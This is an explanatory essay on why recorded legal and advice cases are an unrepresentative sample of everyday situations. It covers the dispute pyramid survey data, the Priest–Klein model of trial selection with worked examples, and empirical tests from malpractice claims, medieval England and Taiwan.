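# Why recorded hard cases differ from everyday situations, and what AI systems trained on them misjudge

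## How a situation becomes a recorded case

People learn much of what they know about judging conduct from cases. Law students read court judgments, philosophy students argue about invented dilemmas, and AI researchers train and test systems on both, along with very large numbers of posts from advice forums. Each of these texts is a recorded case, meaning a situation that someone has written down together with a verdict or a dispute about it. An ordinary situation is anything that happens in some area of life, whether or not anyone disputed or recorded it.

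Except for dilemmas that philosophers invented, recorded cases are a small and unusual subset of ordinary situations. Somebody had to notice each event, object to it, argue over it, write it up and keep the text, and most events drop out at each of these steps. Around 1980, sociologists of law began to count the events that drop out. A few years later, economists developed a theory of one step, the choice between settling a lawsuit and taking it to trial. Neither group was writing about AI, but their work is relevant to any learner, human or artificial, that has read thousands of cases and then has to judge an ordinary situation in which little went wrong.

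### From a late dinner to a dataset

Ben agrees to come to dinner at Anna's at seven and arrives at 7:40. Nobody has yet selected this as a case to record. Other guests also arrive late that evening, many more arrive on time, and all of these are ordinary situations.

For the event to go any further, Anna has to mind the forty-minute delay. If the roast was late too, or if she grew up in a house where seven meant eight, she won't mind and the event ends there. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, call this step "naming": a person tells herself that an experience has injured her. They suspected that naming matters more than any later step. Their example was shipyard workers who had installed insulation for ten years and took trouble with their breathing for granted. Asbestosis became grounds for compensation only once they stopped doing so. People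 are more likely to name injuries they can see, and people who expect better are more likely to name an injury at all. Felstiner and his co-authors suggest that better-off consumers are more dissatisfied with what they buy because they expect more of it, not because the goods are worse.

Then Anna has to blame someone. If Ben was late because his train stopped in a tunnel, she may be annoyed about the evening but have no one to complain about. The events that get past this step therefore tend to have an identifiable culprit, especially one who seems to have acted on purpose. People who blame themselves seldom pursue the matter.

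The next choice is partly Ben's. Anna has to say something to him, which is the "claiming" in "naming, blaming, claiming", and he has to resist. If he apologises and opens the wine, the matter ends there. Felstiner and colleagues define a dispute as a claim that the other side rejects in whole or in part, and they count a compromise offer as a partial rejection. A claim therefore becomes a dispute when the accused person thinks he has an answer, and also when he has none and will not admit it.

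Who decides whether a quarrel is recorded depends on the kind of quarrel. An argument over dinner is recorded only if one of the two people feels strongly enough to post it on an advice forum. When money is at issue, a lawyer usually decides. Stewart Macaulay's 1979 study of consumer complaints, summarised by Felstiner and his co-authors, found that lawyers typically talked clients out of pursuing small grievances against retailers. Whoever makes the record also leaves things out. Trainers of mediators use a story in which a wife hits her husband's lover with a rock. The police and the court deal with the assault, but the women's real dispute, over the husband, comes up again only when a mediator lets them talk.

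Judges, editors and moderators choose what to publish, and they favour what is new, instructive or entertaining. A judge who applies a settled rule for the hundredth time has little reason to publish the result. Publicised cases can then change what people notice. After a woman described on Chicago television how she had won damages from the police for a strip search during a traffic stop, hundreds of other women phoned the station with similar stories.

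Finally, researchers favour texts that are plentiful, complete and easy to search. According to Kritzer's *Studying Disputes*, scholars who follow individual disputes struggle to get reasonably full information on a large number of them, while those who study an institution can observe it closely and read its files, but start from what reached the institution. Sociologists of law first studied appellate courts, and only gradually worked back through trial courts and the police to quarrels between ordinary people.

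A selection effect is a difference between a sample and its population caused by how items entered the sample. The best-studied example is litigation, where the disputes that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, regard this as largely confirmed by four decades of research. Selection effects particularly distort estimates of base rates. A base rate is the share of a whole population that has some property, such as wrongdoing. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 dinner guests arrive late in a city in one month, 900 with a decent excuse and 100 without. The base rate of inconsiderate lateness is 10%. If one in a hundred of the excusable cases is written down, and one in five of the others, the record holds 9 excusable cases and 20 inconsiderate ones. A reader who counts them will conclude that about seven late guests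 in ten are inconsiderate, even if all 29 accounts are accurate.

### Three senses of "hard"

Recorded cases have a reputation for being hard, which can mean several things. A case may be close, with facts so near the line between two verdicts that careful people could reach either one. It may have dramatic stakes. It may also be disputed, meaning that the people in it quarrelled.

Ben's lateness could be a close case without being serious or disputed. He sent a message at ten past seven, which was better than silence but worse than a message at half past six, and sensible people will disagree about whether he owes Anna more than a quick apology. The stakes are low, and Anna lets it go. Few events in everyday life are more serious than a driver running a red light while reading his phone and killing a cyclist, but his conduct is plainly wrong, and if he admits fault and his insurer pays what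 the family asks, there is no dispute. A neighbour who borrows a ladder, keeps it for a year and then claims it is his has started a real dispute, but the ladder is cheap and he is clearly wrong.

The filters favour different kinds of hardness. A stubborn opponent makes a case disputed, whatever its merits. Lawyers' fees discourage suits over small stakes, so the suits that are filed tend to have high stakes. According to the best-known economic model, settlement tends to remove lopsided suits and leave close ones. The claim that "hard cases are over-represented" is therefore three claims, about disputed, high-stakes and close cases. Each needs its own evidence, which may be good for one and poor for another.

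### The dispute pyramid

The fullest attempt to measure how many problems drop out early is a telephone survey from January 1980, analysed in Miller and Sarat's *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (1981). Interviewers reached 5,147 households, about 1,000 in each of five American federal court districts, and asked whether anyone there had experienced any of 33 kinds of problem in the past three years. To focus on mid-sized disputes, Miller and Sarat excluded money problems worth less than $1,000 and kept other kinds, such as discrimination or child custody, that they judged to be similarly serious. About 42% of households reported at least one such grievance. The interviewers then asked whether the household had sought redress from the party it held responsible, whether that party had resisted, and whether a lawyer or a court had become involved.

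The results form a pyramid, with grievances at the base and court filings at the tip. How quickly it narrows depends heavily on the kind of problem. In the table, torts are wrongful injuries and damage, such as those from car accidents, and post-divorce problems are quarrels between former spouses over money or children.

| Per 1,000 grievances | All kinds | Torts | Discrimination | Post-divorce |
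|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims made | 718 | 857 | 294 | 879 |
| Disputes | 449 | 201 | 216 | 765 |
| Lawyer used | 103 | 116 | 29 | 588 |
| Court filing | 50 | 38 | 8 | 451 |

Across all kinds of problem, fewer than half of grievances became disputes, and one in twenty reached a court. Seven in ten people who reported discrimination never made a claim, so most of those grievances ended at the first step. Most tort claims ended one step later, because three in four met no resistance. Miller (1983), in *Erratum for "Grievances, Claims, and Disputes"*, found that a programming error had swapped the codes for full and partial payment. The correction did not change the counts in the pyramid. In the corrected data, 85% of all tort claimants obtained everything they asked for, as did 95% of those who met no resistance. The typical accident claim of that period therefore left some paperwork in an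 insurer's office but no recorded argument.

Post-divorce problems reach court at an unusually high rate because changes to alimony or visiting arrangements often need a judge's approval. Someone relying on court files would therefore badly misjudge how common these problems are compared with discrimination. In the survey, about five times as many households reported a discrimination grievance as a post-divorce one (14% against 2.6%). Multiplying these shares by the filing rates in the table gives a rough estimate that post-divorce grievances nonetheless produced about ten times as many court filings. The exact ratio is unreliable because it rests on 39 post-divorce disputes and a handful of discrimination suits, but chance is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

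About half of the claims that met resistance ended with no agreement, compared with just under a third of all claims in the survey. Someone who studied only these disputes would overestimate how often claims end without agreement, and couldn't detect the error from the disputes alone.

The survey also missed some problems. One person answered for the whole household, and the interviewers could not reach homes without a telephone. Miller and Sarat left out quarrels within the household and problems people had in running a business or practising a profession, though they kept consumers' complaints against sellers. Their $1,000 minimum would have excluded Anna's dinner. People also remembered wrongs done to them better than wrongs they had done. About 2.8% of households reported costly injury or damage through someone else's fault, excluding car accidents, but only 0.5% reported being accused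 of causing any.

The pyramid starts with grievances, so it includes Anna only once she has minded what happened and found someone to blame. Miller and Sarat say they had no count of events that might have led to a grievance but did not. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, add that many injuries people never perceive have "no hope of being recorded" by any survey. If Felstiner and colleagues are right that most of the attrition comes early, the true pyramid is much wider at the bottom than the measured one. The measured pyramid is also more than forty years old. Researchers still survey households about their legal problems, but the American Bar Foundation's *State of the Art in Civil Legal Needs Surveys* (2025) describes law as having lagged behind medicine in basing its practice on evidence.

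### From filing to trial

Even among lawsuits, trial is rare. According to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*, the federal district courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to 30 September 2025, and 1,681 of them (about 0.4%) reached trial.

One mass lawsuit lowers the share of federal civil cases that reach trial. The Northern District of Florida closed 149,259 cases and held 11 trials, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases Terminated, by District and Action Taken*. Over 390,000 claims about 3M's combat earplugs had gone before a single judge there, and Bloomberg Law's *3M Closes on Defective Earplug Litigation Spanning 390,000 Cases* (2025) reports that none remained by September 2025. Without that district, the national rate is about 0.65%. The long decline does not depend on the earplug cases. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases Terminated, by Action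 Taken* puts the share at 4.3% in 1990, 1.1% in 2015 and 0.5% in 2020. The number of trials also fell, from 9,263 in 1990 to 1,681 in 2025, so growth in filings cannot fully explain the decline.

The mix of suits that reach trial differs from the mix that people file. Ordinary contract suits between citizens of different states made up under 3% of the federal cases closed in 2025 but more than 11% of the trials. The largest group of personal injury suits, which includes many mass claims, made up about 40% of closed cases but 7% of trials. A collection of trial records would therefore give a poor picture of what Americans sue each other about, even if the tried cases were no closer or costlier than others of their kind.

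More suits leave a written decision than these trial percentages suggest, because judges also give reasons when they dismiss a case or rule on a motion. Multiplying 0.4% by the 1980 figure of 50 filings per 1,000 grievances would be unreliable. Disputes of the size that Miller and Sarat studied mostly belong in state courts, and federal judges tried a larger share of their cases then.

Judgments show only the end of the process that turns a situation into a recorded case, but a reader can still learn a good deal from them. They may be a sound guide to how a court treats a given set of facts, but they don't show how often those facts occur or what people who never quarrelled thought was fair.

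## How the Priest–Klein model explains which disputes go to trial

Many lawsuits end in a settlement. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) gives the best-known account of which ones go to trial instead. In its model, a dispute goes to trial when the two sides' predictions of the result differ by enough to outweigh the expense of a trial, regardless of how angry the parties are or how shocking the facts are. This is most likely when the facts barely meet or barely miss the legal standard, so close cases make up a larger share of trials than of disputes.

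Priest and Klein argued from graphs and simulations. More than thirty years later, Lee and Klerman (2016) gave the first full proofs in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* and found that some of the original claims hold much more widely than others.

### A dispute as a point on a line

Priest and Klein place every dispute at a point, y, on a line that measures the defendant's conduct, with worse conduct further to the right. The decision standard, y*, is the point where the verdict changes. The plaintiff (the person suing) would win at trial if y is to the right of y*, and the defendant would win if it is to the left. The court always decides correctly, so the only uncertainty is the two sides' uncertainty before trial.

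Klerman, Lee and Liu (2018), in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, give the example of a traffic accident where the speed limit is 30 miles per hour and a driver is liable if she was going faster. Her true speed is y, and the 30 mph limit is y*. She remembers glancing at the speedometer some time before the crash, and the man she hit judged her speed by eye. Both also have witnesses and physical evidence, so their estimates tend to be similar, but neither is exact.

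The plaintiff's estimate is y_p = y + ε_p and the defendant's is y_d = y + ε_d. The errors ε_p and ε_d are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If σ is 5 miles per hour, about two thirds of estimates fall within 5 miles per hour of the true speed.

Each side then works out how likely the plaintiff is to win:

P_p = Φ((y_p − y*)/σ) and P_d = Φ((y_d − y*)/σ)

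Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. P_p is the plaintiff's view of the chance that the plaintiff wins, and P_d is the defendant's view of that chance. A party whose estimate falls exactly on the decision standard puts the chance at 50%.

### When the two sides cannot agree on a price

Whether they settle depends on money. J is the damages the defendant would pay after losing. A trial would cost the plaintiff C_p and the defendant C_d, and negotiating a settlement would cost them S_p and S_d. The least the plaintiff will accept is what he expects from a trial, adjusted for both kinds of cost: P_p J − C_p + S_p. The most the defendant will pay is P_d J + C_d − S_d. If the plaintiff's minimum exceeds the defendant's maximum, no settlement can satisfy both. Writing C for the two trial costs together and S for the two settlement costs, that happens when:

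P_p − P_d > (C − S)/J

The right-hand side is the extra cost of a trial as a share of the damages. Priest and Klein set it at one third in their simulations. For example, if damages would be $90,000 and each side would spend $20,000 on a trial or $5,000 on a settlement, then C − S is $30,000 and the threshold is one third.

In their 2025 essay, Klerman and Lee work through two pairs of estimates that fit the car accident. In the first, the plaintiff thinks the car was going at 30, so he puts his chance of winning at 50%. The driver thinks it was going at 25, one σ lower, so she puts his chance at 16%. The 34-point gap is just over the threshold. With the invented costs above, he won't take less than $30,000 and she won't pay more than $29,400, so they go to trial.

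If both estimates are 10 miles per hour lower, at 20 and 15, the plaintiff puts his chance of winning at 2.2% and the driver puts it at 0.1%. They still disagree about the speed by 5 miles per hour, but their predictions differ by only about 2 points, so they settle. The same thing happens far above the limit. If the car was actually going at 50 and the two sides estimate 55 and 45, both think liability is nearly certain, and they have little to argue about except how much the driver should pay.

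The second example also shows a weakness in the model. A 2.2% chance of $90,000 is worth about $2,000, and a trial would cost the plaintiff ten times that, so he would do better to drop the case. Priest and Klein still assume that he can credibly threaten to go to trial. They also assume that the two sides settle whenever some amount would suit both, although real negotiators sometimes hold out for more and end up in court. Klerman and colleagues dropped both assumptions and found that close cases were still generally more likely to reach trial, though the plaintiff's share of wins could be far from 50%.

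### Why close cases are more likely to be tried

Because a bell curve is tall in the middle and thin at the ends, a small change in a nearby estimate moves a large part of the curve across the standard and changes the predicted chance of winning a lot. When the estimate is far from the standard, the same change has much less effect. For two estimates one σ apart, the gap between the predicted chances is widest when the estimates fall equally far on either side of the standard. Estimates of 32.5 and 27.5 miles per hour, for example, give chances of 69% and 31%, a gap of 38 points.

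The model's formulas also give the chance of a trial at each true speed, averaged over the errors the two sides might make. With σ at 5 and a threshold of one third, the chance is 22% if the car was going at exactly 30. It falls to 15% at 25 or 35, to 4% at 20 or 40, and to about half of 1% at 15 or 45. Even the closest case therefore settles 78% of the time. Half the time, the plaintiff rates its chances of winning lower than the defendant does, and then there is always a sum both sides would accept.

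Whether a case is close depends on the evidence as well as the conduct. Driving 36 in a 30 zone is a close case if everyone is relying on memory, but an easy one if a camera recorded the speed. Machine-learning researchers build a similar sample on purpose when they choose examples near a classifier's boundary for people to label.

Higher damages make a trial more likely. If J rises to $300,000 while the costs stay the same, the threshold falls to 10%, and the chance of a trial for a case exactly on the line rises from 22% to about 40%. If J is $30,000 or less, the threshold is at least 100%, and no disagreement is large enough to justify a trial. The model therefore accounts for two of the three kinds of hardness, closeness and high stakes, and it explains why high stakes can bring cases to trial that are not especially close.

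### Why plaintiffs win about half of trials

If only disputes very near the standard went to trial, about half would lie on each side of it, and plaintiffs would win about half. This prediction, the article's most famous, depends on the selection being symmetric and the litigants being accurate.

Lee and Klerman show the symmetry by measuring each dispute's distance from the standard in units of σ, as z = (y − y*)/σ. The chance of a trial, Π(z), then depends only on z. If a pair of estimates would lead to a trial, reflecting both to the other side of the standard and swapping them between the parties leaves the gap between the two predictions unchanged, so the new pair would also lead to a trial. The new pair is exactly as likely for a dispute at −z as the original pair was for a dispute at z. So Π(z) = Π(−z), and a defendant slightly in the wrong is as likely to reach trial as one in the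 right by the same amount.

The win rate also depends on how many disputes there are on each side. If g(y) is the density of disputes at point y, the plaintiff win rate is:

∫₀^∞ Π(z) g(y* + σz) dz ÷ ∫₋∞^∞ Π(z) g(y* + σz) dz

As σ shrinks, y* + σz approaches y* for any z. Because g is smooth, it then takes nearly the same value over the range of z that matters. The g terms cancel, leaving half the area under a symmetrical curve divided by the whole area, which is 50%. This limit is the same whether the law favours plaintiffs or defendants, and whether the disputes are mostly strong or mostly weak.

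The table shows how quickly the win rate approaches the limit in one invented area of law. Disputes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the decision standard is one standard deviation above the average dispute, so plaintiffs would win 16% of the time if every dispute went to trial. Both sides have equal stakes, and the threshold is one third.

| Size of litigants' errors (σ) | Disputes that go to trial | Trials that plaintiffs win |
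|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 4% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 46% |

Someone who read only the trials in the last row would think plaintiffs in this area of law had nearly an even chance, although only about one in six claims is good. The win rate gets close to 50% only when trials are very rare. At σ = 0 both sides would know the result, so no disputes would go to trial.

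The proof needs g to be continuous at the standard, but it might not be, for ordinary reasons. For example, drivers who know the limit may aim to stay just inside it. Disputes would then cluster on one side of the line, and the density would jump at y*, so it would not look flat even when zoomed in.

### When one side has more to lose

The amount the defendant stands to lose often differs from the amount the plaintiff stands to gain, although the explanation so far has treated them as equal. A manufacturer that loses a product liability case may also lose customers, and other injured people may use the judgment against it. A patent holder that sues has more at stake than the company it sues, because a ruling that the patent is invalid would end its claims against every other company that copied the invention.

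If α is the plaintiff's stake divided by the defendant's, and J is the amount the defendant could lose, the condition for a trial becomes:

αP_p − P_d > (C − S)/J

Suppose α is one half, so the manufacturer has twice as much at stake as the customer. With chances of 50% and 16%, the left-hand side is now only 9 points, so a dispute that used to go to trial now settles. For a dispute exactly on the standard, the chance of a trial falls from 22% to about 3%. The manufacturer will pay a good deal to avoid a judgment, and it refuses to settle only if it thinks its chance of losing is below one in six. It is usually that confident only when it is in the right, so it wins most of the trials.

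Suppose α is 1.5, as it might be for the patent holder. Even if both sides are certain that the patent holder would win, the left-hand side is 50 points and they go to trial, because the patent holder wants more than the other company could lose. Lee and Klerman show that once α exceeds 1 plus the threshold, the plaintiff win rate approaches 100% as σ shrinks, so trials are mostly lopsided cases rather than close ones. If α is no larger than the threshold, no case goes to trial.

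### The five hypotheses

Klerman and Lee's 2025 essay divides the article's claims into five hypotheses. They had proved or qualified the first four in their 2016 paper and rejected the fifth in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014). The 2016 paper also included, as a separate hypothesis, the claim that the limit does not depend on how disputes are distributed.

| Hypothesis | What it claims | Result |
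|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | Disputes that go to trial are not a random sample of all disputes | Proved |
| Fifty-percent limit | With equal stakes, the plaintiff win rate approaches 50% as both sides predict more accurately | Proved |
| Fifty-percent bias | The plaintiff win rate is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial | True if predictions are accurate enough, otherwise only sometimes |
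| Asymmetric stakes | The side with more at stake wins more than half of trials | Proved as a limit |
| No inferences | Win rates reveal nothing about the law or the people applying it | Rejected |

The proofs cover a wider range of situations than Priest and Klein's simulations did. Neither the disputes nor the errors need to follow a bell curve, and the limits hold under two different assumptions about what the litigants know. In the original model, each side interprets its estimate as if disputes were spread evenly along the line. Under the other assumption, litigants take the actual distribution of disputes into account. A plaintiff in the invented area of law above would then know that most disputes favour the defendant, and would be less optimistic. In *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate*, Gelbach (2016) thinks Priest and Klein left out this adjustment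 because of a mathematical slip. Lee and Klerman proved the limits with and without the adjustment, which makes no difference once σ is small enough.

The bias hypothesis would be the most useful one to someone with a collection of judgments, because it concerns real courts rather than an imaginary limit, but it also has the most conditions. Lee and Klerman show that, when errors are large, it holds if the distribution of disputes is symmetrical and log-concave (roughly, a single hump whose tails thin out quickly). The normal distribution has both properties, which is why every row of the table above lies between 16% and 50%. Lee and Klerman also show that neither property is enough by itself. Without some idea of what the settled disputes looked like, a reader can't be sure that the trials are closer to an even split than the disputes they came from.

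When litigants make sizeable errors, selection is only partial, and changes in the law still affect the win rate at trial somewhat. Priest and Klein's no-inferences claim, which would make win rates almost useless as evidence about the law, would be true if selection were complete. In the invented example, suppose that a legislature moves the standard so that plaintiffs would win half of all disputes instead of 16%. With σ at 0.5, the win rate at trial rises from 31% to 50%, a change of 19 points compared with 34 for all disputes. With σ at 0.1, it rises by only 4 points. According to Klerman and Lee, a large enough shift in the law would produce a detectable change in reasonably sized samples under a wide range of plausible conditions.

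Gelbach thinks this is too optimistic, because the available data make it hard to tell whether those conditions hold. Lee and Klerman themselves report a case where they fail. If litigants know how disputes are distributed and make very small errors, a change in the law that favours plaintiffs can reduce the share of trials that plaintiffs win.

### The problem with one third

Priest and Klein based their threshold on lawyers' fees. American plaintiffs often pay their lawyer a share of whatever they recover, usually a third. In New York, lawyers paid this way must file a statement of their fees. Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017) found in *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* that between 2004 and 2013 these lawyers almost always charged one third of the net recovery, the most the rules allowed.

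But the threshold is the extra cost of a trial compared with a settlement, and a flat one-third fee does not measure that. A plaintiff who recovers $90,000 pays his lawyer $30,000 whether the money comes from a verdict or a settlement, so the fee cancels out of C − S. The fee also leaves out everything the defendant spends, which belongs in both C and S. Counting the plaintiff's fee makes the threshold too high and omitting the defendant's costs makes it too low, so the true threshold could be above or below one third.

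The error matters because the threshold makes the model favour close cases. If the threshold were zero, a dispute would go to trial whenever the plaintiff was more optimistic than the defendant. That would happen half the time at any distance from the standard, so close cases would be no more common among trials than among disputes in general. A high threshold concentrates trials among close cases. At 60%, only 8% of disputes exactly at the standard would go to trial, and hardly any of the others.

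The threshold also affects how accurate the litigants appear to be. If trials are rare, either the two sides predict well or trials are so expensive that only a very large disagreement leads to one. Only about 1% of disputes went to trial, but judges ended many of the others by ruling on motions. Priest and Klein assumed that the other 99% settled, and concluded that prediction errors were tiny and that the 50% limit was a good approximation to real courts. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two thirds, and conclude that litigants predict much less accurately than Priest and Klein thought.

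## How far litigation data bear the model out

Priest and Klein assumed that both sides have equally good information, which is unlikely in many disputes. A surgeon, for example, usually knows whether she made a mistake during an operation, but her patient was unconscious. In the early 1980s, other economists were building models in which one side knows its chances at trial and the other knows only how those chances vary across disputes of the same kind. According to Klerman and Lee, these asymmetric-information models have largely eclipsed Priest and Klein's. Trials are an unrepresentative sample of disputes in these models too, but they need not be close cases.

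### When one side knows more

Suppose a hundred patients sue a hundred surgeons over the same operation. Sixty of the surgeons made a bad mistake and would lose 80% of the time at trial. The other forty did little wrong and would lose 25% of the time. Each surgeon knows which group she belongs to, but the patients know only the proportions. As in the earlier example, damages are $90,000, and each side would spend $20,000 on a trial or $5,000 on a settlement.

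A surgeon who made a bad mistake expects to pay $72,000 in damages and would save $15,000 in costs by settling, so she will pay up to $87,000. A surgeon from the other group will pay up to $37,500. If a patient can make only one final demand, he has two sensible choices. If he demands $37,500, any surgeon will settle, and he keeps $32,500 after costs. If he demands $87,000, only a surgeon who made a bad mistake will settle, but this demand is worth about $50,000 to him on average, so he chooses it. The sixty culpable surgeons settle and the other forty go to trial.

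Patients win 25% of these trials, although they would have won 58% if every dispute had gone to trial. Settlement moved their win rate further from 50%. Most of the trials are not close, because the surgeons who refused to pay had good defences. If the patients had held the private knowledge instead, the strong claims would have gone to trial and the weak ones would have settled.

Klerman and Lee credit two economists with showing how this affects the fifty-percent prediction. Hylton (1993) found that the better-informed side generally wins more often at trial. Shavell (1996) proved that plaintiffs could win any share of trials, depending on how the informed side's chances are distributed. The win rate in the example is the less culpable surgeons' chance of losing. If that chance were 60%, and the other surgeons' chance were 95%, patients would make the same kind of demand and win 60% of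 trials. Both results contradict the broader claim that selection brings the win rate closer to 50%. They don't strictly contradict the fifty-percent limit, because the uninformed side never becomes accurate in these models.

Klerman and colleagues point out that it is also unrealistic for one side to know everything. An employee who sues for discrimination after losing her job may know best how her supervisor treated her, while the employer knows best how her work compared with other people's. Each side can also find out some of what the other knows. In their 2018 model, both sides have imperfect estimates and close cases are still the most likely to be tried, but the side that makes the final offer wins more than half of the trials. A plaintiff who makes the final offer can settle nearly all the cases he would probably lose, as well as those he is almost certain to win. The cases left for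 trial are those he is likely, but not very likely, to win.

A lopsided win rate can therefore have two different causes. Plaintiffs may lose most trials because innocent defendants refuse to settle, or because the trials are close cases in which the defendant usually narrowly meets the legal standard. The judgments would describe a lot of blameless conduct under the first explanation and a lot of borderline conduct under the second.

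### Comparing settled and tried cases

The most direct test is to compare settled disputes with tried ones. Settled disputes usually leave little public information, but malpractice insurers keep files on the claims they pay as well as those they fight. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) had doctors review 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers, spending an average of 1.6 hours on each file. The doctors decided whether the patient had suffered an injury and, if so, rated from 1 to 6 how strong the evidence was that a medical error had caused it. A score of 4 or more counted as an error.

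Of the claims that involved an injury and received a score, 889 involved an error and 515 did not. Among claims with an error, 10% went to a verdict, compared with 23% of those without one, so claims without an error made up 37% of the claims but 56% of the verdicts. More than half of the claims without an error showed little or no evidence of one, so most were not close cases, although those that reached a verdict may have been closer than the rest.

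The reviewers knew how each claim had ended, which may have influenced their judgments. Plaintiffs won only 21% of verdicts but received money in 61% of the claims that ended out of court, so a reviewer who leaned towards the actual result would have found fewer errors in the tried claims. This could account for some of the gap. The reviewers' judgments were also only moderately reliable. When a second doctor reviewed a tenth of the files, agreement was good for surgery but poor for missed or delayed diagnoses.

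Priest and Klein assumed that courts always decide correctly, and the malpractice claims cast doubt on that as well. Patients won only 43% of the tried claims in which the reviewers had found an error. Studdert and Mello (2007), in *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"*, found that going to a verdict was the strongest predictor that a claim with merit would go unpaid. Medical error is not quite the same as legal negligence, and juries may sometimes have been right to disagree with the reviewers. But treating these verdicts as correct answers means relying on the stage at which courts and medical reviewers disagreed most about valid claims.

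The other direct comparison comes from thirteenth-century England, where victims or their relatives prosecuted many crimes themselves and could accept money from the accused to stop. Klerman's *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation* examines prosecutions from 1239 to 1263, when royal judges often sent the accused to trial even after a settlement. The judges didn't need anyone to present evidence, because jurors were local men who reported what they already knew. In Bedfordshire in 1247, jurors said that John son of Benedict had settled with Ivo Quarel. They added that John had come upon Ivo fishing without permission, and that Ivo had hit him on the head with a hatchet, tied him up and passed him off as a thief. Despite the settlement, Ivo had to promise the king forty marks, about $40,000 in 2011 money.

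Klerman could therefore see how settled cases would have come out, as well as the verdicts in cases that prosecutors had simply dropped. The table covers the 240 prosecutions for which the records show both the verdict and how far the prosecutor had pursued the case. "Guilty in part" means the jurors convicted the accused of a lesser crime, or of only some of the crimes alleged.

| What the prosecutor did | Cases | Innocent | Guilty in part | Guilty as charged |
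|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 60 | 10% | 8% | 82% |
| Went to trial | 123 | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| Dropped the case | 57 | 74% | 5% | 21% |

Klerman and Lee's 2025 essay reverses the main result of Klerman's own paper, giving 82% for tried cases and 37% for settled ones. Elsewhere, the essay cites that paper as an example of prosecutors rarely winning at trial, which fits only the paper's original figures.

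Both theories can explain the pattern. A convicted defendant usually paid a fine to the king, and the prosecutor got none of it, so defendants had more at stake and good reason to settle cases they might lose. Defendants also often knew more than the prosecutor, especially about thefts that the victim had not seen. Historians suggested to Klerman that guilty defendants may have settled out of remorse or because their neighbours pressured them.

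The main weakness is that the records are missing a verdict for 68 of the 128 cases known to have settled. If all 68 defendants were innocent, the share of settled defendants who were guilty as charged would fall to 38%, almost the same as at trial. Klerman thinks that assumption is implausible because clerks reliably recorded innocent verdicts in dropped cases.

The theft cases show that trials alone can mislead. If defendants have more at stake, they should win most of their trials, yet jurors convicted in 56% of the tried thefts. A researcher with data only on these trials would have counted them as evidence against Priest and Klein. But the conviction rate in the settled thefts was 75%, so defendants had settled the cases they were more likely to lose.

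There is less agreement about whether the amount of money at stake affects which disputes settle. Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, used the statements that New York lawyers file about their fees, which record settlements as well as awards. They multiplied the damages awarded at trial by the plaintiffs' overall chance of winning. The average and distribution of the results were almost the same as for settlements, and they suggest that selection bias may be small or nonexistent. But a guaranteed $50,000 is worth the same on average as an even chance of $100,000, so tried and settled disputes could have similar values even if the outcomes of the tried ones were much harder to predict.

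According to Klerman and Lee, Lederman (1999) found that cases in the American tax court were more likely to go to trial when more money was at stake. That fits the model's condition for a trial, but the effect may not hold everywhere. Huang surveyed people in Taiwan about settling out of court and found that medium-sized claims were the most likely to settle, possibly because people avoid gambling with very large sums.

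### Do plaintiffs win half of trials?

Many more studies look only at the cases that courts decided and test whether plaintiffs won half. Klerman and Lee report that nearly all of them find some other rate. For example, *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?* (Chang and Hubbard 2018) describes a study by Ramseyer and Nakazato in which plaintiffs won about 80% of Japanese suits over deaths in car crashes. Such results don't refute the model, because one side may have had more at stake, trials may not have been rare enough, and nobody knows who would have won the settled cases. But with so many possible explanations, win rates alone can't do much to confirm the model either.

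A better test is whether the win rate gets closer to 50% as trials become rarer. Waldfogel (1993), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, compared trial rates and win rates across types of case and across judges in American federal courts. Plaintiffs won close to half of trials where about one case in ten was tried, but their win rates were often very high or very low where trials were common. Waldfogel also estimated that plaintiffs had more at stake than defendants in contract and property cases, and less in tort cases.

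In a 1998 follow-up, Waldfogel compared cases that ended early in litigation with cases that ended late, and found that the win rate moved towards 50% as litigation went on. If one side had known much more than the other, its win rate should have moved towards 100% as more cases settled. One possible reason it did not is that American courts make each side disclose a great deal of evidence before trial, so an early advantage may have disappeared by then.

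Taiwan is a harder test of Priest and Klein's model, because it has no American-style disclosure and far fewer people have a lawyer. Chang and Hubbard analysed about half a million observations from its civil courts, with unusually detailed data on the amounts in dispute. They report support for the fifty-percent prediction and reject the idea that unequal information pushes the win rate away from 50% as trials become rarer. They describe the evidence as strongly suggestive rather than conclusive. In suits against Chinese government agencies, Cui and Wang also found that plaintiffs usually lost but did better in categories where courts decided fewer cases.

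These tests depend on assumptions about things that court records don't show, such as what each side knew and what it stood to lose. As Chang and Hubbard explain, Gelbach has shown that the main models can all take the same general form. Researchers can therefore usually reconcile a result that seems to contradict Priest and Klein with their model by assuming different stakes or information. Chang and Hubbard make the test stricter by assuming that these hidden factors don't vary systematically between types of case unless there is a reason to expect it.

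Attempts to measure the effect of stakes directly have produced modest results. Kessler, Meites and Miller (1996) examined many types of case and found that plaintiffs won 3.8% less often when defendants had more at stake, as predicted, but the effect was only borderline significant. They also tested other explanations, including unequal information, disputes over damages rather than liability, and conflicts of interest, and most of these had significant explanatory power. Klerman and Lee conclude that the evidence for the fifty-percent hypotheses and for the effect of unequal stakes is weak and at least partly negative, but they are much more confident that tried cases are not a random sample.

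### Why the settlement rate matters

The fifty-percent limit is relevant to real courts only if nearly all disputes settle. About two thirds settle in the United States. Elsewhere the settlement rate is often 20% or lower, and in Taiwan it is below 25%.

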